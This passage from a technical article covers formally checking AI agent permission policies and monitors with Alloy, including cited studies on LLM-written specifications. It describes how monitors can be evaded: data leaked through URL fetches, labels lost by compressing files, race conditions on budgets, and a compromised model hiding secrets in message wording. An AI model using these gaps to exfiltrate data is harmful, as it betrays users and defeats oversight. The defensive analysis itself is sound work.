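Timing can cause a similar failure. If two purchases arrive together, the monitor may check both against the same unspent budget and allow both, even if the budget covers only one. Wei and Xiong's proof about shared budgets requires the monitor to check and reserve the money in one indivisible step, and Agenra's certificates likewise assume that calls run one at a time. The Alloy model of the shared note also allows only one call per step. Splitting each call into a check and an effect, with other calls allowed in between, can reveal such errors. It would also cover Zhou and Zhang's case, in which someone withdraws approval for a message that is still waiting to go out.

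### Missing labels

The bundle policy assumes correct labels, as do Doshi and colleagues' rules for the calendar agent. An author can find out which labeling mistakes matter by separating the resources that are confidential from those that someone has marked as such:

```alloy
sig Marked in Resource {}

pred RepairByMarks {
  all a: Agent |
    some a.holds.grants[Read] & Marked implies
      Send -> External in a.denied
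}

check {
  RepairByMarks implies no a: Agent | bothPowers[a]
} for 3
```

The Analyzer finds an agent that reads an unmarked confidential file and can send it out. The check passes with the added fact `Confidential in Marked`, which still allows harmless files to be marked. An unnecessary mark may block useful work, but a missing one can cause a leak, so it's safer to treat new files as confidential until someone classifies them.

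Labels also have to stay attached when the data changes form. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and emails the archive. A monitor that looks up the archive's label finds none, because the archive is a new file. Li and colleagues' monitor, ConLeash, copies the label to the archive. Wei and Xiong generalize this so that anything computed from several inputs takes on the restrictions of every input. With a language model, this rule can soon restrict almost everything, since anything the model has read may influence what it writes next.

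### Tools that do more than they declare

An agent can send data with a tool that fetches web pages. If it puts a salary into the web address it requests, the site's owner receives the salary. In the bundle policy, permission to fetch from an outside site therefore has to count as both Read and Send.

Wei and Xiong propose that every tool have an effect contract, a signed list of everything a call could cause, including effects on other systems. If the contract is complete and every effect passes through a monitor that checks it against the user's grant, then no call has an effect outside the grant. The proof is short, but it is hard to make a contract complete. For an outside service, a company has to piece the contract together from documentation, program analysis and observed behavior, and an omission breaks the guarantee without warning.

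Tools can also change after someone has approved them. Providers can sign each version of a tool's definition, so that the monitor detects a new version and the administrator can repeat the checks. A signed definition could still be false, because the signature proves only who wrote it. If a tool does something that its contract omits, Wei and Xiong recommend revoking the whole contract instead of blocking only that call.

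### Permissions versus effects

A permission usually specifies a tool, but the people affected care about what the tool does. Permission to use an email tool, for example, does not specify which message goes to whom. Wei and Xiong define an effect as an action on a resource, together with any recipients and any amount, such as "disclose the summary to Alice" or "spend $50".

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks "Always Allow" for a file search because the agent needs prices from the sales folder. The approval also covers a later search of the user's entire home directory. If one tool can both list and delete files, approving it for listing also approves deletion.

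ConLeash instead describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the call has. If a call goes beyond what the user has approved, it asks the user again. It caught 99.4% of such calls in a benchmark of 984 traces from 13 real MCP servers, and 278 of 291 (95.5%) in 50 real agent sessions. An Alloy proof about the rules would not cover the 13 missed calls, because the proof holds only if the monitor classifies every call correctly.

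A shell is the extreme case, because one tool can read, delete, send and install. To represent it honestly in the bundle policy, an administrator would write:

```alloy
one sig ShellBundle extends Bundle {}
fact { ShellBundle.grants = (Read + Send) -> Resource }
```

She must first turn `EachBundleSafe` from a fact into an assertion. Otherwise the two facts together would exclude every instance with both a confidential and an external resource, so the check for leaks would pass vacuously. As an assertion, it fails immediately, as it should.

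The repair still passes in Alloy, but a monitor that receives only the text of a command can't reliably tell whether the command will send anything. A script with a harmless name could open a network connection. The company has to enforce the denial underneath the shell, for instance by running the shell without network access. If that also cuts off every other way of sending, the administrator can change the shell's grants to `Read -> Resource`. A browser tool needs similar treatment, because one click can publish a file or buy something.

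### Keeping the model and the deployed rules the same

A handwritten model may represent the monitor's defaults incorrectly, or fall out of date when someone edits the live rules. It is safer to have a short program generate the `one sig` declarations and the lists of grants from the policy file. The company can rerun the program and the checks after every edit. People then write only the assertions and the function `may`, which describes how the monitor combines the rules.

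The assertions need an independent source. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) had GPT-4o write Alloy specifications of Flipper, a Python library for switching software features on and off, from its documentation and, separately, from its code. According to the documentation, every feature has a unique name, but the code never checks this. The specification based on the documentation made uniqueness a condition to check, and a test that GPT-4o derived from it exposed the bug in all three runs. The specification based on the code made uniqueness a fact, so its tests never included a duplicate name. Tests generated directly from the documentation also missed the bug, although they exercised 68% of the code's branches. The study covers only two libraries, but the same mistake is easy to make with permissions. A model generated from the policy file describes what the monitor allows, so what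 it should allow has to be stated separately.

The generator and `may` can also contain errors. With five agents, 40 tools and 20 resources, there are 4,000 possible calls, few enough for a program to send each one to a test copy of the monitor and compare the decision with Alloy's. If decisions depend on earlier calls, the program has to compare decisions over sequences of calls instead.

Counterexamples also make good tests. For the two bundles, a program can create a dummy confidential file, an outside mailbox and an agent that holds both bundles, then submit the two calls directly to the monitor. If the monitor allows both calls, the leak is real, and the company can keep the test to confirm the repair. If the monitor blocks either call, the Alloy model is missing a rule or contains a wrong one. The test doesn't use a language model, so the result doesn't depend on whether an agent attempts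 the attack.

Wei and Xiong describe how the rule "send this summary to Alice" can become a credential for sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. Each program does its own job correctly, but none enforces the restriction to Alice, so the test should follow the message all the way to the mailbox.

### Permitted calls that still cause harm

Even if all four assumptions hold, an agent allowed to email colleagues can send them wrong figures, and one allowed to edit a calendar can cancel the wrong meeting. Wei and Xiong exclude poor-quality work from their guarantees. They also exclude hidden channels, such as a compromised model encoding a secret in the wording of an innocent message, and the recovery of information that has already gone out.

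Other harms would be easy to forbid but are missed because nobody thought of them. *An empirical evaluation of pre-trained large language models* (Alhanahnah, Hasan et al., 2025) discusses an Alloy model of a university where instructors and teaching assistants may grade assignments. An assistant who is also a student in the class can grade their own work, and any check that the graders are instructors or assistants would still pass.

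Zhou and Zhang point out that people often can't fully describe what they want from an agent until it starts interacting with its surroundings. Alloy can help a little, because a `run` command produces examples for people to inspect. A teacher who sees an example in which a student grades their own assignment will probably recognize the problem, even without having thought of the rule beforehand. Asking Alloy for examples in which one person has two roles makes such discoveries more likely.

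### Specifications written by language models

Few administrators know Alloy, so a company may want a language model to write the Alloy text. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed that models can write correct formulas for simple properties described in English, such as a graph having no cycles. Complete specifications are harder. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 open-weight models each attempted 26 TLA+ specifications. With the best of four prompting methods, 56 of the 650 results (8.6%) passed the model checker, though some failures came from the test setup.

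People also find it difficult to write correct specifications. *Towards More Dependable Specifications*, by Hasan, Alhanahnah and colleagues, cites an analysis of over 93,000 Alloy specifications, which found that about 45% of those by novices were wrong and another 29% didn't compile.

Language models do better at writing examples to test a specification. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) gave GPT-5 a requirement in English and asked for small instances that a correct specification should accept or reject. When the prompt included several sample test cases, 247 of 258 instances were valid. Without samples, only 46% were valid, mainly because of syntax errors. They then tried the instances on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written. With one instance to accept and one to reject per requirement, the tests missed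 38% of the wrong specifications on average. With five of each, they missed 6.4%.

Many of the remaining errors came from ambiguous English. One requirement was that a professor cannot teach colleagues. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, but the word was meant to refer to professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 made this mistake in all three runs, so asking again would not have exposed it. A rule against sending data to "external" people is similarly ambiguous if contractors have company email addresses.

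Language models can also repair faulty specifications. In Alhanahnah and colleagues' best setup, one model proposed a repair, the Alloy Analyzer ran it, and a second model turned the Analyzer's output into advice for the next attempt. With GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, this setup fixed 28 of 38 specifications, compared with 24 for the best conventional repair tool. Only two of the 12 setups fixed the university's grading policy. The most successful setup in Hasan and colleagues' comparison fixed 29 of the 38 but failed on the grading policy. Another setup, a single request that told the model which assertion had to pass, did fix it.

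Asking a language model to review its own work can make the work worse. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) measured this for logic and planning languages. When a language model diagnosed errors, the repairs broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, and broke more specifications than they fixed. When a conventional program diagnosed errors, the repairs broke only 1.3% of the correct specifications. A company should therefore request a repair only after the Analyzer or a person has found a fault, and rerun the older checks afterwards. If the repair changes a rule, someone also has to change the deployed policy.

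Most of the Alloy results come from language models released between 2023 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. For permission policies, the worst errors are formulas that compile but express a weaker rule than the company intended. Someone who knows the policy should still read the assertions, which are usually short, and look at instances to check whether the facts exclude too much.

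*A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development*, a post on the Alloy forum, describes a company where agents write all the specification documents, including the Alloy models, and people judge the collected evidence. The author, an engineer who works on large distributed systems, reports that adding Alloy measurably helped find defects in the specifications but did not measurably improve the code agents generated from them. The post gives no figures for either result.

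Another forum member worried that models drift from the code, as documentation does. The engineer replied that this hasn't been a problem in practice, because each change updates the code, tests, documents and models together, and the teams also test the code against executable models. When a bug appears, an agent first examines the specification and its model to find out whether the design or the code is wrong. A company could investigate a leak in the same way, by entering the agent's calls into the Alloy model. If the model allows the calls, the rules need to change; otherwise the fault lies in the monitor, a label, a tool or the translation of the rules.
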